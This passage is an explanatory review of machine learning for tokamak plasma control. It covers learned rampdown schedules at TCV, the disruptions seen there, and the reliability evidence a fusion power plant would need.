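Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, used learning to plan the rampdown. Their model combines simple equations for energy and particles with neural networks. One network corrects the predicted times for which the plasma holds its energy and particles, by at most 25%. They trained the model on 311 past rampdowns, only five of them from the high-performance plasmas they cared about. It simulates about 10,000 rampdowns per second on one graphics card. Reinforcement learning in this simulator produced a schedule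 for the current, shape and beam power that avoided the stability limits under many random variations. Engineers programmed the schedule into TCV before the shot, and the conventional controllers followed it, with no network in the control loop.

The standard rampdown had disrupted with about 80 kA of current and 4 kJ of energy left in the plasma, while the goal was 40 kA and 0.5 kJ. One of the early optimised shots also disrupted vertically. The planned growth rate of the vertical instability had been tolerable, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall raised it about tenfold. Wang and colleagues added random gap errors to the simulator and trained again. A later shot had similar gap errors, but its growth rate barely changed because the new schedule kept the plasma wider and so closer to the outer wall, which steadies it.

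Wang and colleagues next raised the starting current by 20%, to 170 kA, where they had no rampdown data for this kind of plasma. Both attempts ended safely. In one, a heating beam failed and a tearing mode appeared. The simulator included neither, and the researchers consider it fortunate that the plasma survived. They had also used two of the nine shots to track down an old, previously unknown software fault that spoiled the shape control.

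Training in simulation gives a probability of avoiding the limits, but only for the learned model and the errors its designers thought of. On the real machine, the last five high-performance shots all ended at low current and energy, but the formula for clean runs still allows a failure rate of up to 45%. Wang and colleagues also urge caution because the machine drifts as its wall conditions change, so old and new shots don't come from the same distribution. DIII-D has the same problem. Nuclear News' *New ML framework predicts shifts between shots at DIII-D* reports that a model that kept learning between shots there had 80% less prediction error than fixed models.

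### From an experiment to a power plant

A disruption in a small tokamak usually only ends the shot, but in a larger machine it can do more damage. If every dimension doubles and the pressure stays the same, the plasma holds eight times the energy but the wall has only four times the area, so each square metre takes twice the heat. Larger machines also tend to carry more current, which increases the forces on the vessel. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma. A power plant would also stop selling electricity during every inspection and repair.

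Suppose a plant runs 1,000 pulses a year and can tolerate one disruption a year. Its failure rate must be at most 0.1% per pulse. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 2,995 pulses without a disruption, or about three years of operation. The learned controllers above have each run for between one and a few dozen pulses. Operating the plant can't provide this evidence in time, so most of it would have to come from models and smaller machines.

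Some knowledge carries over from one tokamak to another. The force-balance equation holds at any size, so engineers can build a simulator for a machine before the machine exists. Policies trained in such simulators worked on TCV and then on DIII-D, which is nearly twice as large, though each machine needed its own training. Vertical drift is also slower in a large machine, so its controllers have more time to respond.

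Tearing is a harder case because the predictors learn from failures. The training data for DIII-D's model included 1,476 shots with tearing modes, far more than a power plant could tolerate. The plant's designers would have to start from a model fitted to other machines, whose plasmas differ in size, rotation and heating. Fusion reactions would supply much of the heat in a power plant's plasma, a condition that no small machine reproduces.

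Wang and colleagues have a partial answer. A new tokamak starts at low performance and works upwards, so a model only needs to predict accurately one small step ahead and can be retrained after each step. Their evidence is a 20% increase in current in two shots. But at JET, a large European tokamak, a step of similar size, from 3 to 3.5 million amperes, increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%. Smaller steps and more shots at each level before the next increase would help.

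A power plant will also have fewer sensors than an experiment, and Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, expects neutrons from the fusion reactions to degrade both sensors and actuators. Subbotin and colleagues' second set of policies used 23 to 30 magnetic loops, down from 38 in the first set, but controlled the plasma's shape better because the training had improved. This suggests that controllers can work with fewer sensors from the start, but it doesn't test what happens when a sensor fails during a shot.

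Finally, some faults are specific to one machine. Data from other machines could not have revealed TCV's sticking power supplies or its old software fault. A plant's engineers will have to find such faults in their own machine during the early low-current shots, when a disruption does the least harm.
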